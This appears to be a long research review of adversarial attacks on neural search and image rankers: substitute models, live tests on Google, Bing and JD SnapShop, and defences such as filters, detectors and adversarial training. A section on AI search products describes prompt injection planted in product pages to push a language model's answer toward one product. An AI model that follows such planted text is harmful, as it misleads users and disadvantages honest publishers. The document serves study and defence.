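Adding documents made little difference to the average gain. RELEVANT and the query words each lost exactly 2.5 places of it, although the query words don't depend on a substitute. By the fourth round the collection was complete again, so the victim was probably much like the one in the unchanged test. The experiment is therefore a mild version of what happens on the web, where new pages keep arriving. With documents added, the query words reached the top ten slightly more often than RELEVANT, though the paper marks RELEVANT's figure as a significant improvement over the best baseline.

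Removing documents helped every attack, as expected when fewer documents compete. An unaltered document might also have risen, but the paper gives no figure for that case.

Retraining against promoted documents reduced the attacks' gains the most. The query-word attack lost almost four-fifths of its average gain, while RELEVANT, which kept adapting, lost just over half. PAT's gain fell from 21.6 places to 8.6, even though the researchers also kept updating its triggers. Updating an attack apparently helps when the engine responds to it, but hardly any of RELEVANT's documents still reached the top ten.

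Liu, Zhang and colleagues didn't run RELEVANT with an outdated substitute, so their results don't show how quickly a substitute becomes less useful or how often an attacker should update it. Both the victim and the substitute were BERT models, and the victim's design didn't change. A company that replaced its ranker with a different kind of model could immediately make the old substitute less useful.

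### Testing a change on a moving ranking

The same changes make live rank checks much less useful than in the laboratory. If a web engine took a week to crawl and index each new version of a page, testing PRADA's 50 words one after another would take nearly a year.

By then the page's rank may have moved for other reasons. Competing publishers also edit their pages, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which authors tended to imitate documents that had ranked highly. Rivals could therefore imitate a successful adversarial page. If an edit lifts the attacker's page from 12th to 8th and two rivals then improve their pages enough to pass it, it ends up 10th, even though the edit helped.

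Random movement can also hide small gains. Suppose a page's rank varies between readings with a standard deviation of three places, and a new word improves the average by one place. To make that gain twice the standard error, the attacker would need about 72 independent readings before the change and 72 after. With only one reading each time, a useless word would look helpful in about half the cases where the rank moved. Because PRADA keeps every word that seems to help, it would then fill the page with useless changes and could no longer guarantee that the page ends up at least as high as it started.

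An attacker could test many pages at once or change several words together, but pages on the same subject would compete with one another, and a test of several changes doesn't show which word helped. Using a substitute to write the whole document avoids the wait. But if the page then doesn't rise in the rankings, the attacker can't easily tell whether the substitute was wrong, the engine never retrieved the page, or other signals outweighed the text.

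## What happened when such attacks were tried on live systems?

Su, Hu and colleagues (2014) ran into these delays when they tried to change the rank of their own pages on Google. In *How to Improve Your Search Engine Ranking*, they wanted to know which features of a page raise its rank. They copied two established websites, slashdot.org and coffeegeek.com, to a new domain, which kept the content but not the site's reputation. Google indexed very few of the copied pages. They then built artificial sites with search words in different parts of the pages, planning to edit each page once Google had ranked it. Google's crawler visited about once a week and indexed fewer than 20 pages per site. After several weeks they still had too little data to analyse, so they studied Google's existing results instead.

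### A substitute for Google

In doing so they trained a substitute ranker, though they wanted to explain Google rather than attack it. They collected the top 100 pages for 60 one-word queries, such as "potassium" and "crescendo", and described each page by 17 features. These included how often the query word appeared in the title, the age of the site, and the page's PageRank score, which Google then supplied through its browser toolbar. The substitute multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Su and colleagues chose the weights to minimize

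$$\sum_{i<j} c_i \cdot |i-j| \cdot D(i,j)$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the positions of two pages on Google's list, and $D$ is 1 if the substitute puts them in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The factor $c_i$ makes mistakes near the top more expensive. Putting Google's 50th result above its 5th costs 45 times as much as putting its 6th result above its 5th.

A single set of weights didn't fit the whole list well, so the researchers used three. They used the first to pick the best 50 of 100 pages, trained a second on those 50 to pick 25, and trained a third to choose the final ten.

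They trained on 15 of the queries and tested on the other 45. For 78% of the test queries, the substitute picked at least seven of Google's first ten pages, and for 54% it picked at least eight. Ten pages chosen at random from the 100 would include one correct page on average. Without the repeated narrowing, the substitute got eight right for only 18% of the queries.

These results look similar to the 77% top-10 overlap that Liu and colleagues reached when they copied MiniLM, but the substitute for Google had information that a text-only copy lacks. PageRank had the largest weight of any feature, and the predictions became much worse when Su and colleagues left out PageRank and the page's age.

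New pages were the exception. In another test, the researchers used popular queries and only pages from the past 24 hours, which had no PageRank score yet and probably few clicks. From the remaining features, they could predict at least eight of the top ten pages for 92% of the queries, and at least nine for 77%. The text of an attacker's page may therefore have more effect on its ranking when the competing pages are also new, as they often are for a news story.

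Bing was harder to predict. The substitute picked more than five of Bing's top ten pages for only 44% of the queries. Su and colleagues suspect that a weighted sum is a poor match for Bing's ranker, which they believe was a neural network, and that Bing also used features they couldn't measure. When they tried a neural network as the substitute, it fitted the training queries better than the weighted sum but did worse on new ones. It had only 15 training queries, so this result is weak evidence about the neural substitutes in later experiments, which learned from thousands.

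The method could not measure clicks. Su and colleagues reduced the influence of clicks by choosing obscure queries that lead to little-visited pages, and they left out queries of more than one word. Their 17 features were a small part of the more than 200 that Google said it used.

The weights also don't show what would happen if someone edited a page. A query word in the site's name had one of the largest weights, but sites named after a subject may also be the ones that specialize in it and attract good links. A new site wouldn't gain those links just by putting the same word in its name. Su and colleagues caution that methods like theirs can't push a page to the top, because the page's owner doesn't control factors such as its popularity.

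Other attempts to estimate Google's ranking had mixed results. *Estimating Google’s search engine ranking function from a search engine optimization perspective* also used a weighted sum and found PageRank to be the dominant factor. *An Analysis of Factors Used in Search Engine Ranking* describes linear models and classification trees trained on results from Google's programming interface, but the observable features were not enough to approximate Google's scores well.

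### Removing every result from Bing's image search

Image search offers better evidence about live attacks. Bing Visual Search returns pictures similar to a query picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *QAIR*, altered query pictures slightly so that Bing would return completely different results. Someone who has copied a protected design might use this method to hide the copy from an owner who checks for copies with an image search.

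QAIR combines a substitute with live queries. It measures progress from the ranked list alone, using the loss

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \omega_i\,\varphi_i, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(2^{K-j}-1\right)}$$

where $K$ is the number of original results to remove and $\omega_i$ is the weight of position $i$. If the $i$-th original result is still on the list, $\varphi_i$ is the weight of its new position. If it has gone, $\varphi_i$ is zero.

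With three results, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so an unchanged list has a loss of $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. If the first result drops to second place and the other two disappear, the loss falls to $0.75 \times 0.25$, or about 0.19. The attacker can therefore see that a change is helping before all the original results are gone.

In each round, the attacker uses the substitute's gradients to choose a direction in which to change the pixels. The attacker then submits the picture with and without a small step in that direction and uses the difference in loss to decide how to alter the picture. Each round takes two queries.

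Li and colleagues also describe a way to train the substitute on the victim's results. The attacker submits one picture, submits ten of the results as new queries, and does the same with each new query's results twice more. That takes $1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$ queries, and the training comparisons come from the resulting lists.

However, they tested this copying only on laboratory models. For the attack on Bing, they used ResNet50 as the substitute, a standard image classifier that had been trained on the ImageNet collection and not on Bing's results. They attacked 1,000 pictures, allowing up to 200 queries for each and changes of up to 10% of the brightness range per pixel. The attack succeeded for 98% of the pictures, with an average of 33 queries.

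An attack succeeded if none of the original top 100 results remained in the new top 100. This test is strict for a small collection but looser for Bing, which may have thousands of pictures similar to the query, so the attack can succeed by replacing a hundred pictures of a bird with a hundred others of the same bird. Li and colleagues show such cases and count them as a limitation. The 98% therefore doesn't mean that Bing returned irrelevant pictures 98% of the time. They also warn that some altered pictures may stop working within days because Bing updates its engine often.

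Their laboratory tests show more clearly what copying adds. The table gives success rates on three image collections for three sources of the suggested direction. In these runs, the loss counted how many original results remained.

| Source of the direction | Birds | Online products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1% | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| ImageNet classifier | 32% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Copy of the victim | 37% | 83.6% | 84.4% |

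The ready-made classifier provided most of the improvement over random directions. Copying the victim added two to six percentage points, or five pictures out of 100 for the birds. Switching from the simple count to the rank-based loss helped more, and raised the success rate with the copy to 69% for birds, 90.4% for products and 91.6% for clothes.

Li and colleagues also tested transfer-only attacks, which make no live queries, on the bird pictures. Before any attack, the first result showed the right species for 61% of the pictures. The best transfer-only attack lowered this to 20%, and QAIR lowered it to 16%. Transfer alone was nearly as damaging by this measure, but they give no transfer-only result for Bing. The 98% on Bing and PRADA's 96.7% both come from attacks that could be adjusted repeatedly using the victim's responses.

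### Reordering products on a shopping service

A second live test used no substitute model. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021), Zhou, Wang and colleagues attacked JD SnapShop, which lets customers of a large Chinese online retailer search for products with a photo. Their attack changes the query photo so that the products already at the top appear in an order the attacker has chosen.

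The service returned 50 products per query, along with similarity scores that Zhou and colleagues ignored to make the test harder. They scored each list by checking every pair of chosen products. A pair counted $+1$ if it was in the desired order, and $-1$ if it was in the wrong order or if either product had dropped out of the top 50. The list's score is the average over all pairs. It ranges from $-1$ to $1$, and is about zero for a random target order before the attack. The method tries small random changes to the photo, uses the list scores to estimate which changes help, and adjusts the photo accordingly.

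In the main example, the attack put the top five products into exactly the intended order with 200 queries in about 170 seconds, changing no pixel by more than one of its 255 brightness steps. This was a selected case, and the average results were weaker. With 100 queries per attack and ten products to reorder, the mean score on JD SnapShop was 0.187, meaning about 59% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. With 25 products, 52% of pairs were in the right order.

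The researchers ran the same test on Bing Visual Search, where they needed larger changes to the photo. About 73% of the pairs ended up in the intended order with five products, 58% with ten and 50% with 25. The attack could therefore rearrange a few products fairly often but had no effect on a long list. JD limited each user to 500 queries a day, so the researchers ran at most 200 attacks for each setting.

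A substitute probably wouldn't have helped much. Zhou and colleagues trained several small image models on the same clothing pictures and tested whether altered queries transferred between them. Queries altered to attack one model put about 71% of the pairs in the right order on that model, but only 50% to 51% on the others. The attack failed even on a second model of the same design trained from different random starting parameters.

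This is consistent with QAIR's results, because the two attacks need different things from a substitute. An attacker who wants to remove the original results only has to move the query's vector far enough away from them, and many directions work. Putting five products in a particular order requires moving the vector to a point at the right distance from each one, and another model arranges those products differently.

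### Why images are easier to attack than text

A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and an attacker can change each of them by a tiny amount. PRADA has to match its shifted vectors to real words, but with pixels a gradient translates directly into a new picture. If $c$ is the picture and $L$ the loss, one step is

$$c_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}\bigl(c_t - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(c_t))\bigr)$$

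Each colour value moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and the clip function keeps the total change too small to notice. An attacker without gradients can estimate the direction from a few queries, since a small change to the picture usually changes the result slightly.

The live tests were also easier because, in both cases, the researchers changed the query rather than anything in the search engine's collection. They could submit a new version of the query image and get results within seconds, whereas a web publisher has to wait for the crawler after each change.

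A seller would normally want to change a product's own photo so that it ranks higher in other people's searches. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a separate attack and tests it on standard image collections. The live tests don't show whether it works on a shopping service, where the seller's new photo must first enter the index. To profit from an altered query, a seller would have to get shoppers to use it, for example by posting doctored photos of a popular product on another site and hoping people search with them.

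### Attacks on AI search products

AI search products add another point of attack because a language model reads the retrieved pages and writes an answer. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in a page that the model treats as an instruction. Unlike an attack on a ranker, this only has to influence the answer after the search system has found the page.

In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested whether such text, developed on a laboratory system, would also work on a commercial one. They collected manufacturers' pages for 50 kinds of product and gave a language model eight competing pages at a time. The product that came first in the answer scored eight, the next scored seven, and any product left out scored zero. A second language model wrote text for the start of the target page and revised it based on how well earlier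 attempts had worked.

Pfrommer and colleagues used their laboratory system as the substitute, but didn't train it on the commercial product's answers. They wrote their own instructions to go around the pages, and had the model give each product its own paragraph because Perplexity, an AI search company, typically presents products that way. The laboratory system could still differ from the real one in important ways, since language models tested without any attack varied a lot in how much they relied on a product's name, the content of its page and the page's position among the others.

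The researchers then tried the text on Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model with web access, and report that the attacks transferred effectively. They gave the model their own instructions, so they tested a commercial component rather than the full product that Perplexity's users see.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) reports successful attacks on live AI search engines and on assistants that choose among plugins, which are add-on tools from other companies. One manipulated plugin became up to 7.2 times as likely as a comparable competitor to be chosen. In AI search, each seller had a reason to copy a rival's attack, but as more sellers did so, all the products appeared less often in the answers.

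Later work has made the added text harder to spot. *StealthRank* (2025) describes a method that optimizes text for a high rank while penalizing awkward wording and obviously promotional words. On the open model Llama-3.1-8B, its text had a perplexity of about 76, compared with about 2,449 for an older method. The optimization uses the model's internal output values, which an attacker can get from an open model but usually not from a commercial product. The results therefore show how strong the attack is with that access, but not how much of that strength would transfer to commercial products.

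### Has anyone carried out the whole attack?

Each of these studies tested only part of the attack. None trained a substitute model on a web search engine's text results and then used it to change a live page's ranking.

| Live service | Substitute trained on its results? | What the researchers changed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Bing web search | Yes | Nothing, once they had the substitute | Predicting the top ten pages |
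| Bing Visual Search | No | The query picture | No original result left in the top 100 |
| JD SnapShop and Bing Visual Search | No | The query picture | Pairs of products in the chosen order |
| Perplexity's online model | No | The text of a product page | Earlier mention in the answer |

Su and colleagues came closest to trying such an attack on a live web search engine. They had a working substitute for Google and sites of their own, but they ran their tests on the sites before finishing the substitute and didn't return to them with the finished model. Even if they had, the model could only have identified features to improve, such as the title, and couldn't have generated text as PAT or IDEM does.

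The complete test, in which researchers push a page up a public ranking, is hard to justify ethically because it misleads real users and pushes down honest publishers who never agreed to take part. Researchers who alter their own query picture avoid this problem, since nobody else sees the results. They could limit the harm of a ranking test by using an invented word that nobody searches for, but the page would then have hardly any competitors, and the test would show little about ordinary queries.

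Limited access to live search engines also restricts the research. Li and colleagues said they chose Bing because it was the only image search service that allowed automated queries. Su and colleagues set out to use only public information and to avoid intruding on the engine. A neural substitute for web search would need tens of thousands of results pages, and an engine's terms may forbid collecting them automatically. Doing so may also be illegal, depending on the country and how the researchers obtain the pages. A search company could avoid most of these problems by testing the attack on a private copy of its own system, but outsiders would then have to rely on what the company chose to publish.

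None of these studies documents a spam campaign that used a trained substitute either. Such a campaign would be difficult to recognize, because a page written with a substitute may look much like any other page optimized for search. A similar page could also have been written with a public ranker, or by asking a language model for text on the right subject. To tell which method was used, investigators would probably need the attacker's code or records of the queries used to collect the search results for training.

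## What can a search engine do against copying and transferred attacks?

The search company has query records that outside investigators lack, so it can try to stop an attacker who is still collecting result lists to train a copy of its ranker. If that fails, it can look for the adversarial documents, or change its ranker so that text written to fool the copy no longer rises in the real results.

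### Making the results harder to copy

The simplest defence is to limit how many queries each user can send. At JD SnapShop's limit of 500 a day, the roughly 21,000 page views needed to copy a ranker like MiniLM would take 42 days, but an attacker with 42 accounts could finish in one day. Identifying an off-the-shelf retriever takes 400 queries or fewer, which is within a single day's limit. A much lower limit would block honest users, especially in offices and libraries where many people share an internet address.

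The company can also look for suspicious query patterns. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Chen, 2023) describes detectors that protect classifiers by looking for queries unlike normal inputs. One is called PRADA but is unrelated to the ranking attack of the same name. Another deliberately returns wrong answers to such queries, which also harms any honest user it misjudges.

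In search, the attacker can use ordinary questions. The MS MARCO queries came from Bing's logs, so each looks normal by itself. But it is unusual for one user to ask thousands of unrelated questions, open three pages of results each time and never click. SentAttack would be easier to spot, since ten of every eleven of its queries are whole documents. However, a strict detector would also flag researchers and companies that track their own rankings, and Zhang and Chen warn that attackers can easily change their query patterns.

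Shorter result lists give the attacker fewer comparisons, but SentAttack needs only ten results per query. Shortening the lists would mainly hurt people who read far down them, such as patent searchers.

Small random changes in order also make results worse for honest users. Suppose the engine swaps the first two results in one request out of five. When the best page belongs in first place, its average reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.9. An attacker who repeats the query three times and takes the majority order gets that pair wrong 10.4% of the time, instead of 20%. The engine could keep the same swap for every repeat of a query, but then everyone who entered a swapped query would get the worse order.

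### A test on recommendation lists

Zhang and Chen tested larger changes on recommender systems, which return a ranked list of items based on a user's history. The attacker sent 3,000 made-up histories to Bert4Rec, a transformer that predicts a user's next choice, and trained a copy on the 100-item lists the model returned.

Two of the defences shuffled or reversed each list. The third, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), trains the recommender to return lists that mislead a copy. GRO trains its own imitation of the recommender and uses the imitation's gradients to find, for each position on the list, the item that would most increase its training loss if placed there. If $a_i$ is the item now in position $i$ and $a'_i$ is the more misleading one, GRO adds the loss

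$$L_{swap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\bigl(0,\; s(a_i) - s(a'_i) + m\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the recommender's score, $k$ is the length of the list and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of zero, if the current item scores 2.0 and the misleading one 1.6, that position has a loss of 0.4, and training moves the two scores together. The recommender still has its usual training loss as well, so it has to balance misleading the copy against serving users.

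On two collections of film ratings, GRO preserved the quality of the recommendations better than shuffling or reversing the lists did, and the copy trained on GRO's lists performed worst. On data from the games platform Steam, GRO's own recommendations were slightly worse than the shuffled or reversed lists, but it was the only defence that worked, since copies trained on shuffled or reversed lists recommended about as well as the protected system, or better.

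Shuffling probably fails because the copy can still learn which 100 items belong on the list. The same would happen in search with SentAttack, whose training loss ignores the order of the first ten results. Reversal misled the copy about as well as GRO did when the attacker had collected 1,000 histories, but failed when the attacker had 5,000.

GRO still worked when the copy had a different design from the recommender, but Zhang and Chen didn't test a copying method designed to get around it. They measured how well the copy recommended items, so their results don't show whether attacks developed on the copy would still transfer. GRO would also need changes for search, because it considers every item for every position. Their largest collection had 18,345 items, while MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages. *LLM4MEA* (2025), which describes a newer attack on recommenders, cites GRO as a defence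 but calls research on both attack and defence insufficient.

Even a perfect defence against copying wouldn't stop attackers from using public models. EMPRA still brought 74.3% of the easier targets and 35.1% of the harder ones into MiniLM's top ten when it used a public BERT ranker instead of a copy. Such a defence would weaken PAT far more, since PAT hardly worked with a public model.

### Filters for spam, odd wording and bad grammar

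Wu et al. and Liu et al. both tried a spam detector that scores documents by how heavily they use query terms, giving more weight to words that are rare in other documents. It flags any document that scores above a threshold, so a lower threshold makes it stricter.

PRADA mostly escaped this detector because it swaps synonyms instead of repeating the query. The detector caught 7.1% of PRADA's documents at the loosest of seven thresholds and 19.2% at the strictest. When Wu and colleagues replaced the same number of words with repeated query terms, it caught between 81.0% and 99.4% of the documents.

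Liu and colleagues used higher thresholds and shorter texts, so their figures for PAT aren't comparable with those for PRADA. They tested 50 passages for each attack.

| Threshold | PAT caught | Query insertion caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (loosest) | 4% | 28% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 42% | 92% |
| 0.10 (strictest) | 86% | 98% |

The strictest setting, which looks effective against PAT, also removes many honest passages. *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) tested the same software at a threshold of 0.14, where the detector caught 56% of PAT's passages but also flagged 38% of the unaltered ones. At 0.10 it would have flagged even more.

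Their benchmark contains about 10,000 test passages that PRADA, PAT or IDEM had successfully promoted, along with the originals. Besides the spam detector, they tested three other kinds of filter. The first uses GPT-2 to reject text with high perplexity. The second is a classifier trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable grammar. The third is a RoBERTa classifier trained on about 144,000 adversarial passages and their originals, with or without the query.

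They also added as many as three adversarial passages to each query's list of 1,000 candidates, removed everything the filter flagged, and ranked the rest with MiniLM. The last column of the table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which was 39.2 before the attack.

| Filter | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Honest passages removed | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 36.0 |
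| Query terms | 25.8% | 44.7% | 68.9% | 30.3% | 12.2 |
| Perplexity | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% | 26.2% | 27.3 |
| Grammar | 85.8% | 86.6% | 44.5% | 26.4% | 30.4 |
| Trained, without query | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 1.6% | 38.4 |
| Trained, with query | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.1% | 0.8% | 34.5 |

The first three filters lowered search quality more than the attacks did. The attacks lowered it by about three points, and the perplexity filter lowered it by almost nine more. The query-term filter lowered it the most because relevant passages also tend to contain the query's words. When Chen and colleagues instead chose thresholds that gave the best search quality, these three filters caught at most 1.2% of the adversarial passages.

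When the trained detector was not given the query, it recovered most of the lost search quality, but in a list of 1,000 passages with three adversarial ones, it would remove about 16 honest passages as well as the three. Including the query made the detector more accurate but lowered search quality, because it removed more of the relevant passages. In its training data, the adversarial version of a passage is usually closer to the query, so the detector can learn to treat relevance as evidence of an attack.

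### Detectors and attacks they haven't seen

The trained detectors failed on attacks missing from their training data. A RoBERTa detector trained only on PRADA and the original passages caught 99.8% of PRADA's passages, but 0.4% of PAT's and none of IDEM's. The grammar filter did better. With its threshold set using only PRADA, it caught 82.1% of PAT's passages and 38.8% of IDEM's, but it also flagged more than a fifth of the original passages.

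The attacks in this benchmark didn't adapt to the detectors. An attacker who could run a similar detector might test each draft and keep only those that pass. The detector trained on all three attacks without the query missed 6.4% of IDEM's passages. If each of IDEM's 500 candidate sentences had that chance of passing, about 32 would get through. The attacker could choose the highest-scoring of those, but would probably lose some of the gain in rank.

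Qian tested SilentRetrieval, an attack designed to pass a filter. It keeps its text below a perplexity of 50, as do about 95% of honest passages in the main collection. A separate perplexity check with the same limit caught only 8.7% of its documents, compared with 94.2% for an older attack that ignores fluency. A limit of 30 would reject many honest passages, whose average perplexity is 28.4. The attack could also adapt to that limit, though its top-10 rate fell from 84.6% to 76.3% when its own limit was set to 30. Two detectors that use learned features instead of a perplexity limit did better, but caught only about a third of the documents.

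### Text written by language models

Filters that flag poor language are least effective on text written by capable language models. The 2024 version of *EMPRA* uses GPT-2 perplexity, a grammar classifier and two human annotators to compare several attacks. The last column shows how often the annotators judged a passage free of manipulation.

| Text | Average perplexity | Flagged by grammar classifier | Judged unmanipulated |
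|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.1 | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 53.4 | 16% | 64% |
| EMPRA | 35.3 | 28% | 59% |
| IDEM | 39.3 | 28% | 63% |
| Query insertion | 45.0 | 53% | 50% |
| PAT | 50.0 | 53% | 55% |
| PRADA | 126.2 | 69% | 42% |
| Brittle-BERT | 115.0 | 94% | 47% |

The classifier flagged GPT-4's rewrites less often than the originals, so filtering this text with it would remove more original passages than adversarial ones. It was only slightly better at detecting passages from EMPRA and IDEM. Perplexity separates GPT-4's rewrites from the originals somewhat better, but it hardly distinguishes EMPRA's passages from the originals.

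The annotators considered half of the original passages manipulated, and for several attacks they agreed with each other little more than by chance. Their judgements are therefore weak evidence about any single attack, but they suggest that people have trouble recognizing manipulation in short web passages. Results vary between studies. Readers in the test by Wu and colleagues gave PRADA's documents an average imperceptibility score of 0.85, close to the originals' 0.88 and far above the 0.06 for documents filled with query terms.

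Qian used more readers, ten people with experience in language research. They flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of honest ones and 83.3% of those from the least readable older attack. With 150 documents of each kind, the difference between 14.7% and 7.3% wasn't statistically significant. Even if the difference is real, a human review would miss about 85% of SilentRetrieval's documents.

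### Making the ranker harder to fool

A search engine can instead train its ranker to resist altered text. In a common form of adversarial training, the engine changes an irrelevant passage to raise its score, then trains the ranker to keep it below a relevant one. With a hinge loss, the ranker minimizes

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; m - f(q,d^+) + \max_{\delta} f(q,d^-+\delta)\Bigr)$$

where $f$ is the ranker's score, $d^+$ is a relevant passage, $d^-$ is an irrelevant one and $\delta$ is any change the training allows. Suppose the relevant passage scores 3.0 and the irrelevant one 1.2. With a margin of 1, the loss is zero. If an added phrase raises the second score to 2.6, the loss becomes 0.6 and the ranker has to learn from the pair.

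Training a ranker to resist attacks can make ordinary search worse. Attackers can easily add query words near the start of a passage, but those words also help a ranker find passages that answer the query. If training reduces their weight, some good pages will rank lower. *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (2023) studies this trade-off. Its method adds a regularizing term to the training loss, and it reports good results on both ranking quality and robustness. It leaves defending against other or unseen attacks and reducing the extra training time to future work. Liu and colleagues suggest training victim rankers on PAT's triggers but don't test this.

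Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested retraining against an attacker who adapts, and it still cut RELEVANT's average gain by about half. Their experiment treated any document that rose more than 20 places as suspicious. On a real engine, that rule could also punish honest publishers, since a page may rise that far because its author has added a missing answer.

### Combining or replacing models

An engine can also combine rankers that make different mistakes. Suppose it orders pages by their average rank from two models. An adversarial page that one model ranks 2nd and the other ranks 60th averages 31, so it falls behind an honest page ranked 10th and 12th. CRAFT's sentences brought 79.5% of the easier TREC 2019 targets into MiniLM's top ten but only 41.1% into RankZephyr's. If a page had to reach the top ten of both, at most 41.1% of these targets could succeed. Honest pages that only one model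 ranks well would fall too.

Adapting to several models also seems harder than adapting to one. In Qian's tests, the system's cross-encoder lowered the attacker's top-10 rate. An attacker who had that cross-encoder regained more than half of the loss, but only about a quarter when the system also used BM25.

Extra models also slow down each search. In these tests, the smallest cross-encoder added 120 milliseconds and the largest added 340. A medium-sized one added 180 and stopped almost as many documents as the largest.

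Regular retraining should make an attacker's copy less accurate over time, but it may not affect documents the attacker has already published. Documents that EMPRA generated using a copy of MiniLM worked almost as well on ELECTRA, so an engine that replaced MiniLM with ELECTRA would stop very few of them. A replacement trained on different relevance judgements might do better.

Retraining is more promising against strings that exploit a particular dense retriever. Strings written for Contriever mostly failed on a version of it that had been trained further. But the engine would have to compute a new vector for every document after each retraining, and text that simply looks relevant would probably still work.

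### When the added text reads naturally

A careless but honest writer could have written EMPRA's sentence claiming that anyone can take a prenatal vitamin during pregnancy. If an honest writer and an attacker publish the same passage, a detector that uses only the text must give both the same score. To tell them apart, the engine needs information about whether the claim is true, who published it and why they added it. A relevance model doesn't measure any of these. It is trained on passages that people marked as answering a question, so a fluent false answer can resemble the passages it learned to rank highly.

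An engine could compare a page's claims with other pages, which would help with settled facts but less with new research or local news that only one site has reported. It could also use links and the site's history, which provide information that the page's wording can't. But relying on them favours established publishers over new ones, and an attacker may be able to post on a trusted site.

Intent is harder to judge, because honest publishers also edit their pages to match what people search for. A shop that learns its customers search for waterproof boots may add a sentence saying its boots are waterproof. An attacker could add the same sentence to a page selling boots that leak, and the engine would have to find out whether the boots are waterproof to tell the two edits apart.
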